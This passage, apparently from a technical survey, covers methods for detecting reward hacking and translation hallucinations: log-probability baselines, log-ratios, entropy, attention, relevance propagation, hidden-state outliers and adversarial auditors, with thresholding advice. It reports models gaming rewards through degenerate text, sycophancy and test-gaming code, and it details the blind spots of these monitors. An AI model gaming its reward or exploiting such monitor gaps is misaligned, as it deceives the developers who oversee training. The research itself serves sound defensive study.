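Confidence can become less informative even when the reward does not favour wrong answers. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems, with a reward based on checkable answers. Before training, correct responses generally had higher average log-probabilities than incorrect ones. Training narrowed the gap between the two averages and raised both, so the model became more confident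 in its wrong answers even though it received no reward for them.

The effect was stronger when the researchers penalized entropy, which pushes the model towards more predictable output, and weaker when they rewarded it. This suggests a link between lost diversity and poor calibration, though both could result from the same training updates.

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which the reward was the model's own token-level certainty. In one run, accuracy on coding problems peaked at 15.8% after 20 steps and then fell to 8.3%. By then the outputs were degenerate text of about 8,174 tokens, with an entropy of about 0.007, so a confidence check would flag almost nothing. Adding a drift penalty did not prevent collapse with this reward.

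### Three repairs

The starting model can serve as a baseline because the reward has not altered it. The table uses the whisky example again, with $\beta=0.5$, and assumes that the two versions are the only possible outputs. Its log-probabilities are for whole outputs, not averages per token.

| Measure | Correct heading | Heading with invented rules |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the trained model | −1.25 | −0.34 |
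| Log-probability under the starting model | −0.01 | −4.62 |
| Log-ratio (trained minus starting) | −1.24 | +4.28 |

The trained model's confidence points to the wrong output, while the other two measures point to the invented rules. A third repair is to track how varied the trained model's outputs are, using the starting model only as a baseline.

#### Scoring outputs with the frozen starting model

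The developer keeps a copy of the starting model and uses it to calculate $\ell_{\text{start}}(y;x)$ for each output of the trained model. Each calculation takes a single pass through the copy, without generating any text. Many developers already hold the copy in memory for the drift penalty.

In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test on exploitative outputs. They studied prompts that combine a request with constraints a program can check. When a prompt asked DeepSeek V4 Pro to include exactly five numbers, it answered "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". The program accepted this answer, but three language-model judges gave it an average score of 2.00 out of 10, compared with 9.33 for the model's answer to the same request without the constraint.

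The researchers then trained Qwen3-1.7B with the program's verdict as the reward, and used the frozen starting model to compute the log-probability of each response given the request without its constraints. They also tried using this log-probability in the reward, first as a bonus that grew with it and then as a fixed bonus for responses within a set range.

| Model | Constraint score | Quality (1–10) | Starting model's average log-probability | Length in tokens |
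|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 22.22 | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Trained on the constraint reward | 41.44 | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| The same, with a growing bonus | 36.78 | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| The same, with a bonus inside a range | 28.78 | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |

Training on the constraint reward alone meets both conditions for reward exploitation, and the fall in log-probability from −1.50 to −5.91 reveals it. In the third row, quality was even lower, but the log-probability was higher than at the start. The model had learned to write long, repetitive text, which is easy to predict. Only 17.7% of its pairs of neighbouring tokens were distinct, compared with 71.3% for the starting model. A detector that flagged only low log-probabilities would have missed these responses, so a monitor should also look for unusually high ones.

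Yoon and colleagues set the range separately for each prompt. The lower limit is the log-probability of the starting model's answer to the full prompt, and the upper limit is the log-probability of its answer to the request alone. A response above the upper limit earns no reward. Both limits were necessary, since quality fell to 2.16 without the lower one and to 3.51 without the upper one. Raising the weight of the drift penalty to 0.05 instead of using the range restored quality to 3.98, but the constraint score was then only 23.00, barely above its starting value.

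The pattern also appeared in released models. In three pairs of OLMo 3 models, the version with further reward training satisfied more constraints than its predecessor but gave worse answers, and the predecessor assigned those answers lower probabilities.

These results are averages over many responses, so they do not give the precision or recall of an alarm on a single response. The reward was also a program rather than a learned score. The algebra above holds for any reward, so a similar result for learned rewards is a reasonable inference, but it is untested here. Extending the result to translation is also a reasonable but untested inference, because the studies of universal translations and wrong-language output did not report the starting model's scores for those outputs.

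The frozen model's scores would probably be least useful for failures that ordinary training already makes likely. Pang and colleagues note that a model trained only by maximum likelihood can give a high probability to repetitive or unreasonably short text. Copies and stock sentences about hotels may also score well, since their wording is easy to predict once the output has begun. Conversely, if the frozen model had not yet learned to follow instructions, as in Feng and colleagues' experiments, it may give a low probability to a good translation that only the trained model can produce.

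#### Tracking the log-ratio between the two models

The log-ratio compares the two models' confidence in the same output:

$$d(y;x)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)$$

At the optimum, this log-ratio equals $r(x,y)/\beta-\log Z(x)$, so ranking several outputs of one source by their log-ratios would give the same order as ranking them by reward. A high value therefore identifies an output that training has favoured, but it cannot show whether the output deserved a high reward. The log-ratio is most useful to an auditor who has both models but not the reward, and to a developer choosing which outputs people should read first.

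*Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) uses the log-ratio to compare rewards. It trains a separate model on each reward from the same starting point, then averages the log-ratio per token over that model's own outputs. A high average means the reward has pushed the model towards outputs that were unlikely at the start. If training ends with all the probability on one output that began at 1%, the log-ratio summed over that output's tokens is $-\log 0.01$, or 4.6. The method then gives priority to the reward with the lowest average. This is sensible if exploits are rarer than good outputs under the starting model, but it would favour the wrong reward if the exploit was already common.

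The log-ratio, averaged over the trained model's outputs, is the same divergence that the drift penalty uses. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training with rewards, lists rising divergence as a sign that a model is exploiting the reward through repetition. It describes the reward staying level or rising while the text turns into nonsense.

A small exploit may hardly change this average. Wang and colleagues, in their survey of reward hacking, point out that the divergence adds up all changes in probability, whatever their kind, so a flattering tone can raise the reward while adding little to the divergence. Suppose a 300-token response opens with a five-token compliment, and each of those five tokens has a log-ratio of 3. The compliment adds 15 to the total, but only 0.05 per token over the whole response. A developer should therefore also look for short passages with high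 log-ratios. This advice is an inference from how the average works, and none of these three works tests whether the log-ratio can detect individual exploitative outputs.

#### Tracking loss of diversity

When training concentrates probability on a few highly rewarded outputs, the model's samples become more alike. *What Broke & Why* describes the late stage of this process, when entropy falls from about 0.4 to below 0.05 and the model generates identical texts.

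But diversity need not fall steadily. In the whisky example, the entropy of the choice between the two versions is 0.08 bits at the start, when the correct heading is almost certain. It rises to 0.86 bits when the odds reach 2.5 to 1 for the invented rules, and returns to 0.08 bits when they reach 100 to 1. A monitor that checks only for falling entropy would miss the period when the bad output was replacing the correct one, and at the end it would measure the same entropy as before training.

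Token entropy can also rise in real training runs. *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (2026) reports that it increased sharply when the reward began to collapse, in both models and on both datasets. The paper defines collapse as the reward losing more than half its value within 50 steps and staying low for at least 10. Because the reward fell, this was a failed run and not reward exploitation, but it shows that training problems can begin with more varied output.

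Changes in diversity also have causes unrelated to exploitation. Jin and colleagues found that entropy depended on how varied the training problems were, how many updates the model made per batch, and how far one update could raise a token's probability. During training on mathematics, the correlation between entropy and average score was −0.89 on a coding benchmark but 0.63 on an instruction-following benchmark. When the researchers kept entropy near its starting level, accuracy on a mathematics competition still rose and ended higher than without that control.

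The clearest evidence from a learned reward is still the hotel review that Yan and colleagues' model repeated after training on BLEURT. Yan and colleagues measured the entropy of outputs across different sources. This measure would probably miss the failure of Liu and colleagues' model, which translated into Korean instead of Chinese, because the Korean translations can still differ from source to source.

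## Using attention, source contribution and hidden states

Training against a reward can make a model confident in a bad output, in which case its token probabilities don't help detect the problem. A developer can still measure how much the output depends on the source and examine the hidden states, the vectors that each layer computes. Researchers first used these signals to find detached translations, and they now use similar methods to look for reward exploitation in chat models.

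### Attention to the end of the source

In most dedicated NMT models, cross-attention connects the encoder, which produces one vector per source token, to the decoder. For each output token, the decoder gives every source token a weight, and mixes the encoder's vectors in those proportions. The weights for one output token add up to 1. If $\Omega_{tj}$ is the weight of source token $j$ when the decoder writes output token $t$, the average share of attention that token $j$ receives over an output of $m$ tokens is

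$$\pi_j=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\Omega_{tj}$$

A decoder computes several sets of attention weights in every layer. The attention detectors described here use the average of the sets in the last layer.

In some hallucinations researchers inspected, most of the attention went to punctuation or to the marker that ends the source sentence. These tokens carry little content, so researchers came to see this pattern as a sign that a model was ignoring the source. Guerreiro and colleagues tested two detectors based on this belief on their annotated German-English translations. The first measures the share of attention on the end marker, and almost everything it flagged was a correct translation. The second measures the proportion of source words whose attention, summed over the whole output, is below 0.2. Among the detectors that need no reference translation, only sequence log-probability did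 better than this second one.

The two detectors can disagree because a model may attend heavily to the end marker without ignoring the source words. If the marker receives 55% of the attention and a source word receives 10%, the word still receives a total of 0.5 over a five-token output, well above the limit. The count of ignored words also flagged translations with different attention patterns, including some that followed the source in order but stopped too early.

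Sequence log-probability caught nearly all the hallucinations that the count of ignored words caught, so Guerreiro and colleagues recommend using it instead. However, they tested a model trained without rewards. If reward training has raised the probability a model assigns to its hallucinations, the count may catch some that log-probability misses.

### Distance from the attention of good translations

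Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation*, measure how far an output's attention is from a normal pattern, without specifying in advance what an abnormal one looks like. They use optimal transport, which treats two distributions as piles of earth and calculates the least work needed to turn one into the other.

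Their simpler score compares the attention with an even spread over the $n$ source tokens. If moving attention costs the same whatever the distance, the work is

$$U(\pi)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left|\pi_j-\frac{1}{n}\right|$$

The other score compares the attention with stored patterns from good translations by the same model. Here the cost also depends on how many positions the attention has to move. For a stored pattern $r$, the distance is

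$$W_1(\pi,r)=\sum_{j}\left|F_\pi(j)-F_r(j)\right|$$

where $F_\pi(j)$ is the attention on the first $j$ source tokens added together, and $F_r(j)$ is the same for the stored pattern.

A small hypothetical example uses the German source "Danke für alles." ("Thanks for everything."), which has five tokens including the full stop and the end marker. The developer has stored two patterns from good translations, (0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.10, 0.30) and (0.10, 0.10, 0.15, 0.15, 0.50). The table gives scores for four invented outputs.

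| Output | Attention on the five source tokens | Distance from even | Distance from nearest stored pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.25, 0.20, 0.25, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Correct, much attention on the end marker | 0.10, 0.10, 0.15, 0.10, 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Repetitive loop | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.30 | 1.05 |
| Fully detached | 0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.14, 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.83 |

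Judged by distance from an even spread, the detached output stands out, but the loop looks less suspicious than a correct translation. Judged by distance from the stored patterns, both failures look more suspicious than both correct outputs. The translation that attends mainly to the end marker is no longer suspicious, because another good translation did the same.

In the experiments, the stored patterns came from the 250,000 translations with the highest COMET scores in a held-out set. For each new output, the method draws up to 1,000 stored patterns from translations within 10% of its length and averages the distances to the four closest. A combined detector uses the new pattern's distance from a uniform one if that distance exceeds the 99.9th percentile for good translations, and otherwise uses the distance from the stored patterns.

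The next table gives the results on the 3,415 annotated translations. Figures are AUROC percentages, except in the last column, which gives the false-positive rate at the threshold that detects 90% of all hallucinations.

| Detector | All | Fully detached | Strongly detached | Oscillatory | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored source words | 79.4 | 95.8 | 77.4 | 59.5 | 72.8 |
| Sequence log-probability | 83.4 | 95.6 | 80.2 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
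| Distance from even | 80.4 | 96.4 | 72.2 | 69.8 | 72.2 |
| Distance from good translations | 84.2 | 88.2 | 77.6 | 87.8 | 48.2 |
| Combined distances | 87.2 | 96.6 | 78.9 | 85.7 | 47.6 |
| COMET-Kiwi | 87.0 | 87.8 | 81.8 | 93.0 | 53.6 |
| LaBSE | 91.7 | 98.9 | 89.7 | 84.6 | 26.9 |

The attention method improves on the older internal signals mainly for oscillatory output. The count of ignored words does badly there, probably because every source word accumulates enough attention over a long loop to pass the limit of 0.2. LaBSE is still better overall, but the attention method needs no second model when it runs. Scoring all 3,415 translations against the stored patterns took a little over four minutes without a graphics processor.

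A false-positive rate of 47.6% is still high. On this set, it means about 1,480 false alarms to catch 265 of the 294 hallucinations, a precision of roughly 15%. The rate should be lower on ordinary traffic, because at least one other detector had already flagged most of this set's translations without hallucinations as suspicious.

The combined detector misses exact copies of the source. When a model copies, it attends to each source token in turn, as it does in a good translation, so nothing looks abnormal. Guerreiro and colleagues point out that a simple string comparison finds these copies. The detector also misses mild repetition, such as "unmistakable in design and design".

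Removing the COMET filter on stored patterns lowered AUROC only from 84.2 to 83.3, whereas ignoring length lowered it to 80.7. Most of an ordinary model's translations are evidently normal enough to serve as a baseline. This may not hold after reward training. If more than a third of a model's outputs are one hotel review, as in Yan and colleagues' BLEURT run, unfiltered patterns will include many from that review, and new copies of it will look normal. Filtering by the metric used as the reward would not remove them.

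### How much the source contributes

Attention weights show how the decoder mixes the encoder's vectors at one point in the network. They do not show how far the mixture influences the word that comes out. Layer-wise relevance propagation traces that influence. It starts from the score of the predicted token and passes it back layer by layer, dividing each neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed it:

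$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{z_{ij}^{+}}{\sum_{i'}z_{i'j}^{+}}\,R_j$$

Here $R_j$ is the relevance of neuron $j$, and $z_{ij}^{+}$ is the input it receives from neuron $i$ if that input is positive and zero otherwise. The formula leaves out each neuron's bias term. A neuron with a relevance of 0.6 and inputs of 3, 1 and −2 passes back 0.45, 0.15 and 0.

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, extended the method to the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current translation and language models. The total relevance stays constant on the way back, so they could split each prediction between the source tokens $x_i$ and the output tokens written so far, $y_j$:

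$$\sum_i R_t(x_i)+\sum_{j<t}R_t(y_j)=1$$

In their English-French models, the source's share fell as the translation grew longer. Models that had seen more training data relied more on the source. The researchers also made models continue the beginning of an unrelated sentence, which imitates a translation that has started wrongly. The source's share then dropped sharply, even after a single unrelated word.

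Voita and colleagues used source contribution to test Wang and Sennrich's explanation that minimum risk training (MRT) reduces hallucinations by making a model rely less on its own previous words. They compared training methods by giving models the beginnings of translations unrelated to the source sentence. The model trained with MRT kept the highest source contribution and concentrated it on the fewest source tokens. Training on scored translations can therefore strengthen a model's use of its input, though this may not hold for rewards that do not use a human translation.

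#### A classifier for hallucinations

An unrelated beginning only imitates a hallucination, but Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, studied outputs that a model had produced by itself. They altered English sentences with misspellings, changed capitals or an extra word, and kept 2,200 cases in which a good Chinese translation turned into a hallucination. The source's total share was slightly higher in the hallucinations than in the good translations, by about 0.1. The end marker's share of the source contribution was almost the same in both, at 10.8% and 11.2%.

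Hallucinations and good translations differed in how the source contributed. In hallucinations, the contribution came from a few source tokens, often near the beginning, and stayed on them from one output word to the next. In good translations, it moved through the sentence. Xu and colleagues measure this by the cosine similarity between the contributions at neighbouring stretches of the output. If the contributions of three source words change from (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), the similarity is 0.26. If they change only to (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the similarity is 0.99, which is a warning sign of hallucination.

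The researchers trained a network with fewer than 400 parameters on about a thousand artificial cases, using these similarities and the contributions of the first and last source tokens as inputs. They tested it on translations of EU legislation (German to English) and TED talks (English to Chinese), both kinds of text unfamiliar to the models. Bilingual annotators had labelled 189 of the 423 English outputs and 111 of the 408 Chinese outputs as detached.

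| Detector | German–English precision | Recall | AUROC | English–Chinese precision | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source contribution | 87.3 | 76.2 | 91.4 | 87.5 | 85.6 | 96.5 |
| The same features from attention | 54.3 | 89.0 | 70.1 | 36.0 | 71.0 | 68.6 |
| The model's own probability | 33.3 | 3.4 | 37.7 | 35.4 | 91.9 | 49.8 |
| COMET-QE | 72.2 | 71.4 | 82.4 | 32.4 | 99.1 | 89.4 |
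| LASER | 81.6 | 54.0 | 89.5 | 54.6 | 64.0 | 75.3 |
| XLM-R trained on artificial errors | 91.3 | 21.0 | 45.6 | 94.9 | 83.2 | 93.3 |

The same features were much more informative when computed from relevance propagation than from attention. The similarity between neighbouring stretches contributed most, and without it AUROC fell to 76.6 and 80.0. The model's probability was no better than chance for Chinese and worse than chance for English, although sequence log-probability had performed well on Guerreiro and colleagues' data. Xu and colleagues found that the model gave low probabilities to good translations with rare words and high probabilities to hallucinations made of common words. Confidence can therefore be a poor detector of hallucinations on unfamiliar text even without reward training.

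Hallucinations are far rarer in practice than in these test sets. On 10,000 ordinary news sentences, nine of the 20 outputs the classifier rated most suspicious were real hallucinations. When the classifier and LASER were each set to flag 1% of outputs, both flagged the same nine, and eight of those were real hallucinations. The classifier can also miss a translation that goes wrong because a long passage contains rare or unknown words, since the translation model may still be following the source.

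### Models with a single stream of text

General language models usually have no separate encoder. The instructions, the source and the output so far form one sequence, and a single attention mechanism covers it all. Only the attention detectors depend directly on cross-attention. The table lists what each method would need on such a model.

| Method | Needs an encoder-decoder model? | Changes for a single stream |
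|---|---|---|
| Ignored source words, optimal transport | Yes, as defined | Use the attention from output tokens to the source passage in the prompt, rescale it, and collect new patterns from good outputs |
| Relevance propagation | No, though the rules must fit the network | Add up the contributions of the source passage separately from instructions and earlier output |
| Xu and colleagues' classifier | No, once the contributions are available | Train it again on the new model's outputs |

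These changes follow from how the methods work, but rescaling the attention on the source passage to add up to 1 hides the total attention the model gave to the source. A developer should record that total before rescaling.

The adapted methods suit translation better than open-ended chat. A translator works through its source, so the words that contribute most should change as the translation proceeds. If a user asks for "a story about a dragon", the same few words may influence every sentence, and a method that checks for this change would flag a good story. For chat, it may be more useful to measure how much the user's request contributes in total, but a long system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) can distort this measure unless the developer counts it separately.

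Contextual dependency strength is a rougher measure of whether a response uses its prompt, and it needs only token probabilities. It is the response's perplexity without the prompt minus its perplexity with the prompt, where perplexity is $\exp(-\ell)$ for an average log-probability of $\ell$. Suppose a specific answer has an average log-probability of −0.5 with the prompt and −2.0 without it. Its perplexities are 1.65 and 7.39, so the difference is about 5.7. A stock compliment might average −0.5 with the prompt and −0.7 without it. Its perplexities would be 1.65 and 2.01, a difference of only about 0.4, because the compliment is nearly as likely after any other prompt.

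### Energy loss in the trained model

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, looked for a sign of exploitation in the hidden states of the model under training. They define the energy loss of a layer as

$$\Delta E=\|h^{\text{in}}\|_1-\|h^{\text{out}}\|_1$$

where $h^{\text{in}}$ and $h^{\text{out}}$ are the vectors entering and leaving it, and $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. A layer that turns (3, −2, 1) into (2, −1, 1) has an energy loss of 6 − 4 = 2. For a whole response, they average the loss over its tokens.

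They trained Llama3-8B, Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B on dialogue and summarisation with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm for training on a learned reward. Energy loss in the last layer rose gradually in all four models, and it rose most in responses that GPT-4 had labelled as reward hacking. GPT-4 used a list of known behaviours, such as excessive caution and redundancy, and people agreed with more than 95% of its labels. Other layers showed less consistent patterns.

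The proposed link to translation hallucinations is weaker use of the prompt. In three of the models, responses with excessive energy loss had lower contextual dependency strength. Miao and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the mutual information between prompt $X$ and response $Y$, which measures how much one reveals about the other:

$$I(X;Y)\le\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[(\Delta E(X)+\alpha)^2\right]+\log\sqrt{2\pi\sigma^2}$$

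where $\sigma$ is a positive constant and $\alpha=\mathbb{E}\|h^{\text{out}}\|_1-\mathbb{E}\|h^{\text{in}}\|_1$. They conclude that higher energy loss lowers this limit as long as the loss is below $-\alpha$, and leave the case above it open.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because the limit would not change if training raised the energy loss of every response by the same amount. By definition, $-\alpha$ is the average energy loss, so the expectation in the formula is the variance of the energy loss. The paper's other theoretical result fits the experiments better. It limits the response's relevance by the size of the last layer's output vector. That vector shrank during training, which accounted for much of the rise in energy loss.

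The researchers then subtracted from the reward a penalty for any change in energy loss from the starting model. On Llama3-8B, GPT-4 preferred the resulting model to one trained with plain PPO in 76% of comparisons on helpfulness prompts, and preferred the plain PPO model in 7%. Against PPO with a drift penalty, the figures were 59% and 11%. These results support using the energy loss penalty in training, but they don't show what share of responses with high energy loss are exploitative, which a developer would need to know before using energy loss as an alarm.

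### Outliers in a reward model's representation

A reward model also computes hidden states, and these may separate exploitative responses from good ones with the same score. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, built a reward model, InfoRM, for which this is possible. Before predicting a reward, it compresses each response into a short vector $S$. Training balances two aims:

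$$\max\; I(S;Y)-\beta\,I(X;S\mid Y)$$

where $X$ now stands for the pair of responses that people compared and $Y$ for which one they preferred. The first term keeps information that predicts the preference, and the second removes the rest.

To find unusual responses, the method computes the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of these vectors for the starting model's responses. The distance of a new response with vector $s$ is

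$$D^2=(s-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)$$

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which counts a deviation more heavily in directions where the starting model's responses vary little. Suppose the vectors have two uncorrelated entries, both with mean zero, and variances of 4 and 0.25. A response at (3, 0) has $D^2=9/4=2.25$. A response at (0, 1.6) is closer to the mean in Euclidean distance, but has $D^2=2.56/0.25=10.24$.

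If the starting model's vectors follow a normal distribution, $D^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives the probability of a value at least as large as the one observed. For the two responses above, the probabilities are 0.32 and 0.006. The method flags a response when the probability is below a limit such as 0.01. The share of flagged responses, called the Mahalanobis outlier probability, measures how severe exploitation has become.

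Miao and colleagues tested this with Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on 15 datasets. Responses that GPT-4 labelled as hacked lay much further from the starting model's responses than others did. The share of outliers stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. Ordinary distance and cosine similarity did not separate hacked responses from the others well. In a standard reward model, outliers were not a reliable sign of exploitation, so developers cannot apply the test to just any reward model. The main text plots the separation but does not report precision or recall for individual alarms.

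The limit of 0.01 also needs checking. The researchers discard the starting model's most extreme responses to bring the data closer to a normal distribution, then estimate the distribution from the rest. This can make the estimated spread too small, so that more than 1% of ordinary responses fall outside the limit. A developer can measure the real rate by applying the test to new responses from the starting model.

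InfoRM also worked better as a reward. On helpfulness prompts, GPT-4 preferred the Llama2-7B model trained with InfoRM in 58.5% of comparisons and the one trained with a standard reward model in 13.9%. When the researchers added a penalty for large Mahalanobis distances, the outlier share stayed low throughout training. Because training then penalizes the distance itself, a low share is no longer independent evidence that exploitation has stopped. GPT-4's comparisons, which are a separate check, also favoured the penalty.

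### A detector trained against an exploiting model

InfoRM's test is built without examples of exploitation. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) produce such examples in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* by training a language model, the Hacker, to exploit a fixed reward model. A small classifier, the Auditor, learns to detect these exploits from the reward model's last hidden state before the score. The Hacker is trained to earn a high reward while avoiding detection by the Auditor, so its exploits change as the Auditor improves.

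A high-reward response from the Hacker may simply be good, so the method needs a rule for choosing the bad examples. It compares each one with the response that people preferred for the same prompt and the one they rejected:

$$S=(1-C)\,G$$

$G$ is the reward for the Hacker's response minus the reward for the preferred response, divided by the reward gap between the preferred and rejected responses. $C$ is the cosine between two directions in the reward model's hidden space, from the rejected response to the preferred one and from the rejected response to the Hacker's. If the rewards are 1 for the rejected response, 2 for the preferred one and 4 for the Hacker's, then $G=2$. With $C=0.1$, the score is 1.8 and the Hacker's response is a likely exploit. With $C=0.9$, the score is 0.2, because the Hacker's response differs from the rejected one in much the same way as the preferred one does.

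Ordinary training then uses the finished Auditor by multiplying each reward by $A^{\gamma}$, where $A$ is the Auditor's estimate of how likely the response is to be genuine and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the adjustment. This works as intended only for positive rewards, because a reward of −2 would rise to −0.2 if $A=0.1$ and $\gamma=1$. Beigi and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of exploitation with Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B. "Retrained reward" means a reward model trained further on the Hacker's examples, without the Auditor.

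| Measure | Starting model | PPO | PPO with drift penalty | Retrained reward | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate (%) | 34.1 | 67.6 | 53.8 | 43.1 | 36.4 |
| Helpfulness | 44.8 | 79.2 | 70.1 | 70.4 | 78.6 |
| Summary length (tokens) | 142 | 341 | 261 | 184 | 157 |
| Overlap with reference summaries | 22.8 | 24.1 | 23.5 | 23.8 | 25.0 |
| Programs that game the tests (%) | 3.8 | 56.9 | 43.7 | 32.3 | 18.4 |
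| Programs that pass hidden tests (%) | 31.6 | 37.1 | 34.8 | 36.8 | 38.4 |

The Auditor removed most of the rise in all three behaviours and kept nearly all the gains in usefulness. The retrained reward model learned from the same Hacker, so the difference between the last two columns comes from the Auditor. Most of these measures are more objective than a general label of "hacked". The sycophancy test checks whether a model keeps a correct answer when the user disagrees, and hidden tests show whether a program works. But GPT-4 judged which programs gamed their tests.

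On at least one measure, plain PPO does not meet both conditions for reward exploitation. Training with it made gaming far more common, but more programs also passed the hidden tests than before training. A detector of exploitative behaviour can therefore raise many alarms while average quality is still improving.

The Auditor also helped suppress kinds of exploitation it had not trained on. Exploitation generalized too, as a Hacker trained only to game code tests became 22.5% more sycophantic. The results table reports the Auditor's effect on training, not how often it judged individual responses correctly.

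### How close the parallel is

The translation detectors and the chat detectors share two ideas, though neither idea from translation applies fully to chat. The first is that failures lie far from normal outputs, which is the basis of both the optimal transport test and InfoRM's test. The second is that a failing model makes little use of its input, which underlies the work on source contribution and energy loss.

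A large distance from normal is harder to interpret after reward training. Guerreiro and colleagues compare a model with its own good translations, so a large distance means the model has done something unusual. InfoRM compares a trained model with its starting model, but training is supposed to change the responses. A large distance may therefore also reflect a desired change, such as learning to admit uncertainty or to give a translation when asked. An exploit that the starting model already produced often will look normal, just as an exact copy of the source does to the attention detectors.

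Only some exploits come from neglecting the input. A hotel review that appears regardless of the source is a clear case, and a stock compliment is a milder one. But a sycophantic answer depends closely on the opinion in the user's prompt, and when Liu and colleagues' model translated into Korean instead of Chinese, its output still followed the source. Measures of source contribution would probably not detect either of these.

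The labels used to test the two groups of detectors also differ in quality. Professional translators or bilingual annotators labelled the translations by comparing them with their sources. GPT-4 labelled the responses used to test InfoRM and energy loss, using a list of behaviours that researchers already associated with exploitation. Its high agreement with people shows that it applied the list consistently, but not that the list is complete or that the reward caused the behaviour in each response it flagged. A detector that matches these labels may only detect caution and repetition, and could miss an exploit that nobody has described.

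Detectors that read a reward model's hidden states are also limited to the information those states contain. InfoRM removes information that does not help predict people's preferences. If all the responses in its training data were in the requested language, language would not help predict which one people preferred, and the compressed vector might not record it. The vector for a fluent answer in the wrong language could then lie close to those for the starting model's responses, so the detector might miss it, although a language identifier would catch it.

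## Setting thresholds, testing a detector and acting on its alarms

Before a developer can use a detector, someone has to decide which scores raise an alarm and how to respond to it. Both decisions require human-labelled outputs. At a failure rate of 0.1%, a translator would have to read about 1,000 randomly chosen outputs to find one failure.

### Building a test set when failures are rare

The sampling method that Guerreiro and colleagues used for their German-English corpus works for any model. Without seeing the scores, people label the outputs that each candidate detector scored worst, plus a random sample from a wider band of poor scores. The worst-scored outputs supply as many failures as possible. The wider band shows what a detector flags at a less strict threshold, where most of its false alarms arise.

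A test set made up only of outputs that some detector flagged overstates the failure rate and leaves true recall unknown. Suppose a detector catches 265 of the 294 hallucinations in the German-English corpus. Its measured recall is 90%, but if the model had produced 600 hallucinations and the detector had missed all the others, its true recall would be 44%. The set also puts later detectors at a disadvantage, because it lacks the failures that only they would have found.

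For their dataset in 18 translation directions, Dale and colleagues combined the worst-scored outputs with two other samples. One was uniformly random, and the other made suspicious outputs more likely to be drawn without excluding the rest. If the developer records each output's chance of selection, the bias can be removed afterwards. Pinterest does this every day to estimate how often its users see content that breaks its rules, as Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. Risky content is more likely to enter the sample, but everything has some chance, and each labelled item counts in inverse proportion to that chance. For a count of failures, the estimate is

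$$\hat{F}=\sum_{i}\frac{1}{p_i}$$

where the sum runs over the failures found in the sample, and $p_i$ is the probability that failure $i$ would be selected. The next table applies this to an invented pool of 100,000 outputs.

| Group | Outputs | Labelled | Chance of selection | Failures found | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the detector | 1,000 | 500 | 50% | 150 | 300 |
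| Not flagged | 99,000 | 500 | 0.51% | 1 | 198 |

Failures make up 15% of the labelled outputs but only about 0.5% of the pool. The detector's estimated recall is 300/498, or 60%, but this depends heavily on the one failure in the second row. The estimate would have been 100% with no failures in that row and 43% with two. Even if the developer had found none in 500, they could say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate among unflagged outputs was below about 0.6%, which allows for up to 594 missed failures and a recall as low as 34%. A developer who needs to know recall should therefore spend most of the labelling budget on unflagged outputs, especially those just short of the threshold.

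### How rare failures limit precision

Consider a detector with 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 1%, and a million outputs of which 0.1% are failures.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Sound outputs | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 alarms are real, a precision of 8.3%. Perfect recall would raise precision only to 9.1%. The developer would have to cut the false-positive rate to 0.09% to make half of the alarms real. Reducing false positives can therefore improve precision far more than raising recall can. Dobi and colleagues draw the same conclusion for rare violations, and they write the instructions for their labelling model mainly to reduce false positives.

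A developer who knows the detector's error rates can estimate the true failure rate from the number of alarms. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a standard correction for this, which in the present terms is

$$\hat{\theta}=\frac{a-f}{r-f}$$

where $a$ is the share of outputs flagged, $f$ the false-positive rate and $r$ the recall. Here it gives $(0.01089-0.01)/(0.9-0.01)$, which is 0.1%, as it should be. But a small error in $f$ ruins the estimate. If the developer had measured $f$ as 0.9%, the result would be 0.21%, and with 1.1% it would be negative. The correction is therefore of little use until failures are about as common as false alarms.

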